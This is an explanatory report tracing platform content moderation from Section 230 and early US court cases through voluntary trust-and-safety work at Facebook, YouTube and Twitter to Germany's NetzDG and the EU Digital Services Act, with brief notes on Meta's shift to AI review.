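# Platform content moderation: from voluntary trust-and-safety teams to legal duties and age checks, and what this suggests for AI developers

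## What content moderation is and who was legally responsible for it

Content moderation means deciding which user posts and accounts an online service removes, restricts, labels or leaves up, and carrying out those decisions. The people who write and enforce the rules usually work in a department called trust and safety. For decades American companies did most of this work by choice, under a 1996 statute that left the decisions almost entirely to them. Since 2017, legislatures in Germany, the EU, the UK, Australia and many US states have turned parts of it into legal duties, and plaintiffs in the US have sued over the way companies built their products. AI developers are at an earlier stage of a similar change. Much of their safety work is still voluntary, and lawmakers and courts are working out how much of it should stay that way. The platforms' long history shows how companies act when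 such work is voluntary, when the law requires it, and when they are sued.

### One post, from rule to appeal

On April 25, 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board, under the title "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts". Buyers were told to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran phoned AOL the same day and an employee promised to remove it, but similar posts kept appearing, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. This account comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the 4th Circuit's ruling in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which took Zeran's version of events as true because the case never reached a trial.

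A large service today would remove the same post only if it broke a rule. Crude jokes about a bombing are mostly lawful in the US, and a company can ban or allow them as it likes. Most large services forbid giving out a private person's phone number so that strangers will harass them. Company rules generally go well beyond the law, as they do with spam, so most moderation decisions never raise a legal question.

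Next the company has to find the post. A user can report it, as Zeran did by telephone. Software can also reduce each upload to a short string of characters, called a hash, and look for that string in a list made from files that reviewers have already judged illegal or forbidden. This works well on copies of known child abuse images but cannot detect a newly written advertisement. Once a reviewer has removed the T-shirt picture, the company can add its hash to the list and catch reposts. The third method is a classifier, a statistical model that learns from past decisions and estimates how likely each new post is to break a given rule.

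Classifiers can screen every post, but when few posts break the rules, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If a service gets a million posts a day and 1,000 break a rule, a classifier that catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones will flag 900 bad posts and 9,990 good ones. More than nine in ten of its flags are mistakes. A company can reduce these mistakes by raising the score at which the software acts, but the software then misses more bad posts. Companies usually let software remove the near-certain cases and send the doubtful ones to people.

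A human reviewer then checks the post against the rule, often with little context. The advertisement alone, for example, doesn't show that "Ken" is a victim and not a seller. If the reviewer finds a violation, the company can remove the post, close the account or take a milder step. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by the field's professional association, lists warning screens, labels, reduced visibility and blocking particular features among these. The person who posted can then appeal, and someone reviews the post again.

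Few of these moderation practices existed in 1995. According to TSPA, almost no technology company had a dedicated moderation team before the early 2000s, and few designers thought much about appeals. One exception was AOL's rival Prodigy, which had written guidelines, software that screened every post for offensive language, and contractors who could delete messages. A court ruled that this moderation made Prodigy liable for its users' posts, at least in principle.

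### CompuServe, Prodigy and the cost of looking

American defamation law had long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a libel is as liable as the person who wrote it, while a newsstand that sells the paper is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) traces the constitutional side of this rule to 1959, when the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books whether or not they had read them. Booksellers under such a law would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

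Online services did not fit neatly into either category. They carried far more of other people's words than any newsstand, but they could also delete a single sentence or ban a single writer, which a newsstand could not.

A federal judge in New York took up the question in *Cubby v. CompuServe Inc* (1991). CompuServe offered subscribers more than 150 forums, and an outside firm ran its Journalism Forum. The forum carried a daily newsletter, Rumorville, which its publisher uploaded directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. When Rumorville called a competing product a "new start-up scam", the competitor sued both CompuServe and the publisher. The judge compared CompuServe's service to an "electronic, for-profit library" and applied the distributor's standard. The judge dismissed the claims against CompuServe because the plaintiffs had no specific evidence that it knew or had reason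 to know of the statements.

Four years later, the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy argued that it was a distributor like CompuServe, and that nobody could read the 60,000 messages its users posted each day. The judge agreed that bulletin boards should generally count as distributors, but found Prodigy different because it marketed itself as a family service and had guidelines, screening software and contractors to support that claim. Its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" made it a publisher, and so potentially liable for a post it had never noticed.

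Together, the two rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate. A company that looked at nothing kept the same protection as a newsstand, while one that removed some bad posts risked liability for every post it missed. The judge in the Prodigy case considered this and replied that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. That might be true of a small, expensive service. It is hard to believe of Prodigy, which carried 60,000 messages a day and faced a claim that *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), by the press-freedom group RCFP, puts at $200 million.

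The ruling had limited practical force, though. It came from one trial judge, on a preliminary question, and Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit that October in return for a statement of regret. As RCFP reported, the firm also agreed not to oppose Prodigy's effort to have the ruling overturned. Congress acted before companies had spent years under publisher liability, so the episode provides no evidence of what they would have done.

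### Section 230

Congress was rewriting US telecommunications law when the Prodigy ruling came out, and some members were worried about children finding pornography online. Three weeks after the ruling, the Senate added the Communications Decency Act to its bill, with criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors. In the House, Republican Chris Cox and Democrat Ron Wyden offered an alternative. They wanted to free companies to screen material themselves and keep federal regulators out of it. The House adopted their text by 420 votes to 4 and, as Kosseff recounts, negotiators then put both approaches into the final law of 1996. The Supreme Court struck down two of the criminal provisions the next year, but the Cox-Wyden text survived as Section 230.

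Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, has two key provisions. Under (c)(1), no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Under (c)(2)(A), no provider or user is liable for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material they consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Broadly, (c)(1) covers what a company leaves up and (c)(2) covers what it takes down, although courts have also applied (c)(1) to takedowns.

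In their report, which Goldman reproduces in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, the negotiators said explicitly that one aim was to "overrule Stratton-Oakmont v. Prodigy". The rest of the provision's purpose is harder to determine. Kosseff points out that Congress never held a hearing on it, and that the negotiators did not record why they deleted a clause barring the Federal Communications Commission from regulating the internet. They also added a sentence blocking lawsuits under inconsistent state laws. The sponsors had promoted the bill largely as a way to keep regulators out, but it became mainly a defence in court.

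Judges had to decide how strong a defence Section 230 gave, and Zeran's case mattered most. The law was in force by the time he sued AOL. Zeran argued that it abolished only a publisher's liability, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor because he had told the company about the posts. The 4th Circuit disagreed and held that Section 230 bars liability even after notice. It gave three practical reasons. A company that can be sued for leaving a post up but not for removing it will remove whatever draws a complaint. Screening would bring more bad posts to the company's attention and so create more liability, the same problem Prodigy had faced. And anyone who disliked a post could threaten the company with liability just by sending a complaint.

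The court cited no data for these predictions. The statute's text could also have been read more narrowly, as Kosseff acknowledges, but other courts quickly followed *Zeran*, and Cox and Wyden endorsed the broad interpretation in a 2023 Supreme Court brief. The resulting rule is unusually generous. Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating and added none for failing to moderate, so a company that ignores every complaint gets the same protection under (c)(1) as one that employs thousands of reviewers.

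The shield does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress removed it for certain sex-trafficking claims. *Section 230* (2024), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, divides the courts' test for (c)(1) into three conditions. The defendant must be a provider or user of an online service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else must have provided the information. The defence fails if any condition is not met. Plaintiffs who bring design claims challenge how a product works instead of what its users posted, so that they can argue they are not treating the defendant as a publisher. A shorter Congressional Research Service brief, also titled *Section 230*, describes their results as mixed. For AI companies, the equivalent question is whether a chatbot's answers count as somebody else's information.

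### Safe harbours with conditions

Section 230 did not cover copyright, which Congress handled differently in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act created a safe harbour, a rule that shields a service from liability if it meets certain conditions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure, usually called notice and takedown. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the infringing copy. The service must promptly remove the copy and tell the user who uploaded it. That user can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The service must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court. Services must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, but they do not have to search for violations.

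This is the notice-based liability that the 4th Circuit had warned about a year earlier, with some safeguards. Wrongly accused users can send a counter-notice to seek to have their material restored, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages. Both safeguards depend on people being willing to use them. A user who would rather not give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court has little reason to contest the removal of one video.

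The EU applied a looser version to all illegal content. Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects a host from liability if it has no actual knowledge of illegal material and, once it gains that knowledge, "acts expeditiously to remove or to disable access" to it. The directive has no standard notice form and no counter-notice. Article 15 forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store.

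| | Section 230 (US, 1996) | Copyright safe harbour (US, 1998) | e-Commerce Directive (EU, 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it covers | Most civil claims over users' posts, except intellectual property | Copyright claims for money | Claims over any illegal material that users store |
| What a host must do to keep it | Nothing, under (c)(1) | Remove on valid notice; close repeat infringers' accounts | Remove promptly once it knows |
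| The user's way back | None in the statute | Counter-notice | Member states decide |
| General duty to monitor | None | None | Member states may not impose one |

Zeran would have had a stronger case under the European rule. His first phone call would arguably have given AOL knowledge of the post, and AOL could then have lost its protection from liability by delaying.

The difference also complicates the idea that early moderation was purely voluntary. Sullivan (2023), in *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, credits Section 230 with the legal certainty that let companies build moderation teams, beginning at firms like eBay and Yahoo in the early 2000s. Sullivan runs an industry partnership and could be expected to favour the companies' freedom. TSPA adds that many teams began partly to comply with laws such as the copyright act and the directive, which is why some still work closely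 with the legal department. Both accounts can be true, since Section 230 made it legally safe to moderate, while companies relying on the conditional safe harbours risked liability if nobody read the complaints.

### Liability, mandates and four stages

From here on, "liability" means an obligation to pay for harm or unlawful conduct after the fact, whether a court imposes it or a company accepts it in a settlement. Stratton Oakmont sued to establish liability in this sense. A "mandate" is a duty that a law sets in advance and a regulator enforces, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, a law might require platforms to have a complaints system and fine those that don't.

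Safe harbours protect hosts that meet certain conditions, but don't require hosts to meet them. "Responding to takedown notices is always voluntary", the Copyright Office explains. A host that ignores a copyright notice only loses its protection and faces whatever copyright claim the owner can prove. For a large company, that threat may work about as well as an order, but the company can still weigh the cost, and it pays nothing unless someone sues.

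The move from voluntary moderation to legal duty has gone through four stages:

1. Company choice. The service writes its own rules and decides how hard to enforce them.
2. Informal government pressure. Officials ask, threaten or negotiate voluntary codes, with no binding law behind the request.
3. Duties about process. The law requires a company to take reports, explain removals, hear appeals or assess risks, and leaves most decisions about individual posts to the company.
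4. Duties about outcomes or access. The law requires a result, such as the removal of certain posts by a deadline or the exclusion of children below a certain age.

The stages can coexist. The e-Commerce Directive, for example, left hosts free to write their own rules, made their legal protection depend on removing illegal material, and required governments, in Article 16, to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

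They also do not always come in order. The US started near the end of the sequence, with the criminal penalties of 1996, and returned to company choice when the Supreme Court struck them down. Congress tried again in 1998 with a law, still in the U.S. Code, that threatens commercial websites with fines of up to $50,000 and six months in prison for knowingly making material "harmful to minors" available to minors. A site had a defence if it asked for a credit card, an adult PIN or a digital certificate of age. Federal courts kept the law from ever taking effect. White House pressure has been just as reversible. The next president revoked a May 2020 executive order on social media moderation less than a year after it was issued.

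Section 230 may not be permanent. In March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee heard testimony on whether and how to change it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). A legislative analysis from the California Assembly cites a bipartisan bill in Congress that would end it over two years. Other proposals would keep the protection but attach conditions. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* has a category for bills that would protect a company only if it accepted new obligations, such as a duty of care, meaning a duty to take proportionate steps against foreseeable harm. That would bring American law closer to the conditional protection Europe adopted in 2000, though the condition would be much broader.

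## Voluntary moderation at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter

Section 230 made it legally safe for American companies to moderate or not, as they chose. The largest still hired tens of thousands of people to moderate. They were mostly responding to groups that could cost them money or cause them trouble: advertisers, app stores, users, their own staff, the press, and governments considering new laws. In the 2020s some of these groups lost influence, and some politicians began pushing companies to moderate less.

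### Why companies moderated without a legal duty

Advertisers had the most direct influence, since they supplied most of the revenue. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was running well-known brands' ads on extremist videos. The British government and the *Guardian* suspended their advertising in March, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson soon followed. Google apologised within days. YouTube stopped placing ads on its smallest channels, and in December Google promised to have more than 10,000 people working on rule-breaking content in 2018. Some of these changes protected only the brands, though. Removing ads from a video may satisfy the advertiser, but the video can stay on the site.

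App stores can make the more drastic threat to stop distributing an app. In 2019, after the BBC found people selling domestic workers through Instagram and other apps, Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its store. Facebook then moved quickly against the sellers. Internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that the company had known about the trade before Apple complained, so it seems to have acted more because of Apple's threat than because it had learned of the trade.

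Users can leave too, but they do so individually. In a leaked memo of February 2015, Twitter's chief executive Dick Costolo told staff that the company was losing core users because it handled trolls so badly. Later that month, Twitter said it had tripled the team that dealt with abuse reports. Press coverage sometimes took longer to have an effect. The *Guardian* published leaked parts of Facebook's internal rulebook in May 2017, and Facebook published its detailed rules eleven months later.

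Staff pressure had a weaker effect, at least in the best-known case. In June 2020 hundreds of Facebook employees staged a virtual walkout because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had left up a post by President Trump about shooting looters. The post stayed up. Later that month Zuckerberg said Facebook would label posts that broke its rules but were left up because they were newsworthy. Large advertisers were joining a boycott at the time, so it is hard to tell whether they or the staff persuaded him.

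The fear of regulation was clearest after March 15, 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live and that nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after it ended. It removed 1.5 million copies in the first day, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload, so about 300,000 got through before being removed. Within three weeks Australia had made it a crime for hosts to leave such footage up. In May, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter signed the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments led by New Zealand and France, and Facebook began temporarily barring users who broke its most serious rules from livestreaming. The companies had their own reasons to act after a massacre, but by then Australia's law had also shown them that the alternative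 to voluntary action could be criminal liability.

### What they built

The workforce grew fastest in 2017 and 2018. Facebook had 4,500 content reviewers in May 2017, when it announced 3,000 more. That October it said it would double its wider safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites a later Meta figure of 40,000, which covers security as well as moderation and so overstates the number of people reading posts. It also cites TSPA's estimate of more than 100,000 trust-and-safety workers worldwide.

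Most of the people who review posts work for contractors. In October 2022, Twitter employed 107 moderators directly and used 2,613 employed by other firms. Blackwell describes typical contract reviewers as low-paid workers who judge hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, under rules that often change.

The companies also pooled their lists of known material. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a hashing method that recognises an image even after someone has resized or slightly altered it. Services could then check uploads against shared lists of child abuse images. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist material in 2016. Its main weakness became clear after the Christchurch attack, when people re-cut the video and filmed it off their screens, and Facebook had to share hashes for more than 800 visually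 distinct versions.

Google began publishing figures on government requests for user data in 2010, according to TSPA. According to Sullivan, the first reports on how YouTube and Facebook enforced their own rules did not appear until 2018.

In 2020 Facebook set up and funded the Oversight Board, an outside panel that hears appeals. A user who has lost an appeal to the company can ask the Board to take the case. The Board picks a few, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company, though its advice on general policy does not. Zuckerberg said the rulings would bind even him, according to Space Mart's *Zuckerberg* (2019), a reprinted AFP story. The Board has overruled the company, as in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, where it ordered the removal of a deepfake that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had decided to leave up. But the Board decides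 only a handful of cases, so it can do little about the millions of other decisions, and Meta remains free to change its rules.

### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. His takeover showed how quickly an owner could undo voluntary moderation work. The best staffing figures come from *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024), a summary by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety got the figures by serving a legal notice on the company, and found that the company's reply did not fully comply.

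| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators, employed | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators, contracted | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Musk cut about half of Twitter's workforce, as Blackwell notes, so trust and safety shrank less than the rest of the company. The cuts hit engineers and policy staff hardest, while most contracted reviewers kept their jobs. Twitter disbanded its outside advisory council in December 2022 and did not replace it. It reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which eSafety took to be Australian, without giving them extra scrutiny.

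After the sale, the median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. In the figures X supplied about Australia, the share of hateful-conduct reports in which Twitter found a violation changed little, from 0.86% before the sale to 0.75% after it. The company had no staff dedicated solely to hateful conduct at either point.

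Losing advertisers had been enough to change YouTube's behaviour in 2017. Many advertisers also left Twitter, but Musk had taken the company private and was willing to lose them. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported a rise in slurs on the site, and claimed that the group had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A court dismissed the suit in March 2024, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Regulators in the EU and the UK have since taken action against X under new laws.

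### Measuring hate speech on X

It is harder to establish whether users then saw more hate speech. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, made the most careful before-and-after comparison. They collected English posts containing slurs from short random intervals between January 2022 and June 2023, then used software that scores text for toxicity to remove the milder posts and most pornography. Of 100 remaining posts they read, 91 were clearly hateful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. They also collected posts containing ordinary words such as "thing" for comparison.

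The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose about 50% after the purchase, from 2,179 to 3,246, while ordinary posts rose 8%. Total likes on hateful posts rose 70%, but likes per post rose only 13%, so most of the extra attention came from the increase in posts. X told eSafety that posts it labels as hateful get 81% less reach. That claim and the estimates above could both be true if X labels only a small share of hateful posts.

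The study can't show how much of the rise was due to the staff cuts. Hate speech began rising just before the sale, when Musk had not yet fired anyone. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, and the US midterm elections were also approaching. X then cut off the researchers' data access, which left them with a smaller comparison sample for 2023. The count also misses coded language and anything not in English.

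Accounts of the takeover often cite a larger increase from *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It found that hate speech quadrupled immediately after the purchase among users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. Blackwell wrongly presents this as a figure for the whole platform.

Moderation at the old Twitter was also weaker than the comparison might suggest. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with all 375 million public tweets from September 21, 2022, about five weeks before the sale, and had trained native speakers label a sample of 540,000. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear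 than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero for hate speech, including tweets calling for violence.

Musk ran Twitter for four of the five months, so the new management may be responsible for some of this failure. But Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate that Twitter removed only 3.6% of hateful English tweets within a month, which suggests that the problem predated Musk.

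They also estimated what better enforcement would cost. In their simulation, software ranks tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement, and people review the top of the list. With the staff Twitter reported having, this would have prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech. Preventing 80% would have cost 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English, but 7.9% for all eight languages studied. The English figure looks affordable, but the total would have been a large expense for a company that lost money in most years, which helps explain why Twitter didn't take it on voluntarily.

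### Meta since January 2025

Meta cut back its moderation without a change of owner. On January 7, 2025, it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US and rely instead on Community Notes, which users write and rate. It relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and limited automated searches mainly to severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. It would usually act on lesser violations only after a user complained.

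In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) blamed governments and "legacy media" for pushing companies to censor. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that he also named "recent elections" as a catalyst. A few weeks earlier, Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had written to Meta accusing it of joining a "censorship cartel" and raising the prospect of a government review, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Informal government pressure had helped expand moderation after Christchurch, but in this case it was pressure to moderate less.

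There was also a reasonable case for the changes. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals had been mistakes. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission and pointed out that some of those mistakes had suppressed LGBTQ+ content. Inserra (2025), of the libertarian Cato Institute, praised the looser rules as support for freer expression in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*. In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the US had fallen by about half, and it reported small rises in bullying and violent content on Facebook. These figures are Meta's own and cover only one quarter.

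In 2026 Meta moved to replace human reviewers with AI. In March, Meta (2026) said it would rely less on outside contractors and deploy more advanced AI "over the next few years", once the systems consistently beat its existing methods. It said that in early tests AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The timetable soon shortened. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year.

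Meta had also announced 8,000 layoffs in May, which APC says included staff on the teams that deal with abuse. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered.

In October the Oversight Board (2026) issued a public statement about Meta's handling of elections in Brazil and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", an American protest movement against Trump. Combs's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals. A month later Meta employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams", some at about half their former size, were working with AI that misread nuance, especially outside English. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation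 push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises their account and Meta's reply that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and catch 10% more violations.

The employees and the company could both be right, because an average can improve while errors become more common in smaller languages or in political disputes. Meta gave no breakdown. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 657 account takedowns on Meta's services in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025, but this count also rises when more people learn where to report. Tonneau and colleagues offer some independent evidence for the employees' view, having found that GPT-5.1, a general model from late 2025, caught most hate speech only by also flagging a great many innocent tweets. Meta's specialised systems may well do better, but outsiders have no comparable test of them.

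### Did voluntary teams delay legislation or prepare it?

Safety teams also benefited companies politically. Citron and Waldman (2026), in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, argue that American technology companies resisted legal reform for decades by pointing to their moderation practices and the people behind them. Their claim carries more weight because Citron advised many of these companies. If the argument is right, safety teams were valuable to their employers partly because they persuaded legislators to hold off, and that value falls when legislators lose interest or start objecting to moderation itself.

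This account fits events at Meta fairly well but those at Twitter less well. Musk cut safety staff just as the EU was adopting the Digital Services Act, its main law on platform moderation. A company that kept those staff only to ward off regulation would have cut them at a different time.

Defenders of the voluntary period reply that the teams worked out how to do moderation in the first place. Sullivan rejects describing the internet as a "wild west" and calls online spaces "far from unregulated". Companies were already running appeals, publishing enforcement figures and giving expert groups a faster way to report abuse when European legislators wrote versions of all three into law. If they had legislated in 2005, they would have had far fewer working examples to copy.

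This is a good argument for letting companies experiment, but a weaker one for leaving them unsupervised. In its last transparency report before the sale, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. But the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, which needed 540,000 hand-labelled tweets, found that Twitter removed hateful tweets little more often than ordinary ones.

Legal duties alone may not solve this. Citron and Waldman think trust and safety is surviving as compliance work, and that paperwork is replacing joint efforts to make products safer. A company could then offer an appeals form, publish a report and complete a risk assessment while still leaving most of the abuse online.

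## Germany's takedown law and the EU Digital Services Act

Germany tried voluntary commitments before it legislated. In December 2015, Facebook, Google and Twitter promised the justice ministry that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded youth-protection body, tested the promise by reporting illegal posts as an ordinary user would. In early 2017 it found that YouTube had removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, responded with a bill, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in June 2017.

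### NetzDG and the fear of excessive removal

NetzDG covered social networks with at least 2 million registered users in Germany. Once someone complained about a post, the company had 24 hours to remove or block it if it was "manifestly" unlawful, and normally seven days if the case was less clear. The Act relied on about twenty existing crimes, such as incitement to hatred, and created no new speech offences. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on them every six months. Companies could be fined up to €50 million, though the government meant the fines for badly run complaints systems, not single wrong decisions.

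The government could fine a company for leaving illegal posts up, but not for removing lawful ones. Critics therefore expected companies to delete any post that users complained about, as the 4th Circuit had predicted in *Zeran*. The first reports, for early 2018, did not fit that prediction. YouTube removed about 27% of the items that users reported under the Act, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%.

These rates don't show whether platforms removed too much, because nobody outside the companies knew how many complaints were justified. Facebook's figures were especially hard to interpret. It kept its NetzDG form separate from its ordinary reporting button, so it counted only 886 complaints, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints. *An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and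 Leerssen, 2019) found no conclusive evidence of excessive removal, but the companies' reports had too little detail to test for it properly.

In a 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, lawyers examined comments that had disappeared from large German Facebook pages and YouTube channels and judged about 99% of them legal. The study is often cited as proof that NetzDG's critics were right, but it is weak evidence of the law's effect. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and company rules forbid much that the law allows. About 95% of the deleted comments were also legal in Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG.

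There is better evidence that the Act reduced hate speech. Andres and Slivko (2021) compared German tweets with Austrian ones before and after it took effect and found that German tweets about migration became less hateful, while tweets on other subjects did not change. Their study doesn't show how many lawful posts Twitter removed.

### Reports, reasons and appeals

Parliament added an appeal procedure to NetzDG in 2021 and repealed most of the Act in May 2024 because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) had superseded it. The DSA has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. It keeps the e-Commerce Directive's safe harbour and ban on general monitoring duties, and leaves other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. It sets no 24-hour deadline, and most of its new duties concern process.

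Under the EU Digital Services Act, any host, including a plain web-hosting company, must give users an electronic way to report posts they think are illegal. If a report is precise enough to make the illegality obvious, the host is treated as knowing about the post and can lose its safe harbour by ignoring it. A host that removes a post must tell its author which law or rule the post broke, whether software was involved in the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, meaning hosts that spread users' posts to the public, must also send these reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

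Platforms must then give both the post's author and the person who reported it at least six months to appeal for free, and cannot let software alone decide the appeal. Either person can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing for this, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to follow the decision. By contrast, the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts are binding.

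Platforms must also prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of at most €10 million are exempt from most of the platform duties.

### Extra duties for the largest services

The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Each year they must carry out a systemic risk assessment, an analysis of the harms their services may cause. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, list the four categories it has to cover:

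- illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- civic discourse, elections and public security
- public health and the protection of minors

Article 35 then requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. These can include changing a service's design or recommendation system. This goes further than NetzDG, because an infinitely scrolling feed can be a risk even if every post in it is legal.

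An independent auditor must check the company's compliance every year. The company must keep a searchable archive of its advertisements and let qualified researchers study public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a regulator have also been able to request internal data. The Commission supervises these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue, would be almost $10 billion.

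### One risk, from assessment to audit

YouTube's first assessment, which Google published in late 2024, discusses comments that endanger children but appear under harmless videos. For example, a family might post a clip of a child doing gymnastics, and strangers might leave sexual remarks below it. Removing the video would punish the wrong person, so the problem is partly how YouTube's comment system works.

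In Google's (2025) six-step method, the company classifies risks, identifies specific ones, estimates the "inherent" risk, assesses its own preparedness, chooses further mitigations and reports the results. For the gymnastics video, the inherent risk would be the probability and severity of the abuse if YouTube had no safeguards. Google would then consider its existing safeguards, such as filtering or disabling comments, and estimate the residual risk. If that was still high, it would look for further mitigations.

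Google admitted that the inherent rating was "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", since YouTube has never operated without safeguards. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) found a bigger problem. Google listed 40 risks but published no table of their ratings, and it described some only in phrases such as "a much lower residual risk". Readers therefore can't tell whether Google considered predatory comments a greater danger than, say, medical misinformation, or how much any safeguard helped.

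The auditor, EY, found that Google had complied "in all material respects" with the duties to assess and mitigate risk. It also recommended that Google document its scoring well enough for an auditor to repeat it. Bernard points out that this suggests EY had approved ratings it could not reproduce. Google promised better explanations in its 2025 assessment.

Audit scores have since risen. In the second year, EY found that Google had met 331 of the 352 obligations it examined across five services. KPMG (2026) reports that negative opinions across the industry fell from 11% to 6%. Some of the improvement must reflect real work, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and KPMG had helped design Google's method.

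A high audit score can also leave out the most important duties. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". But according to Bernard, the auditor declined to assess most of the duties on risk assessment and mitigation because the Commission was already investigating Meta over them.

### Article 28 and the guidelines on minors

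Article 28 applies to all platforms that minors can use, except the small exempt firms. These platforms must ensure a "high level of privacy, safety, and security" for minors, and may not show users advertising based on profiling when reasonably certain that they are minors. The article also says that platforms need not collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, which left them with no clear duty to identify the children they had to protect.

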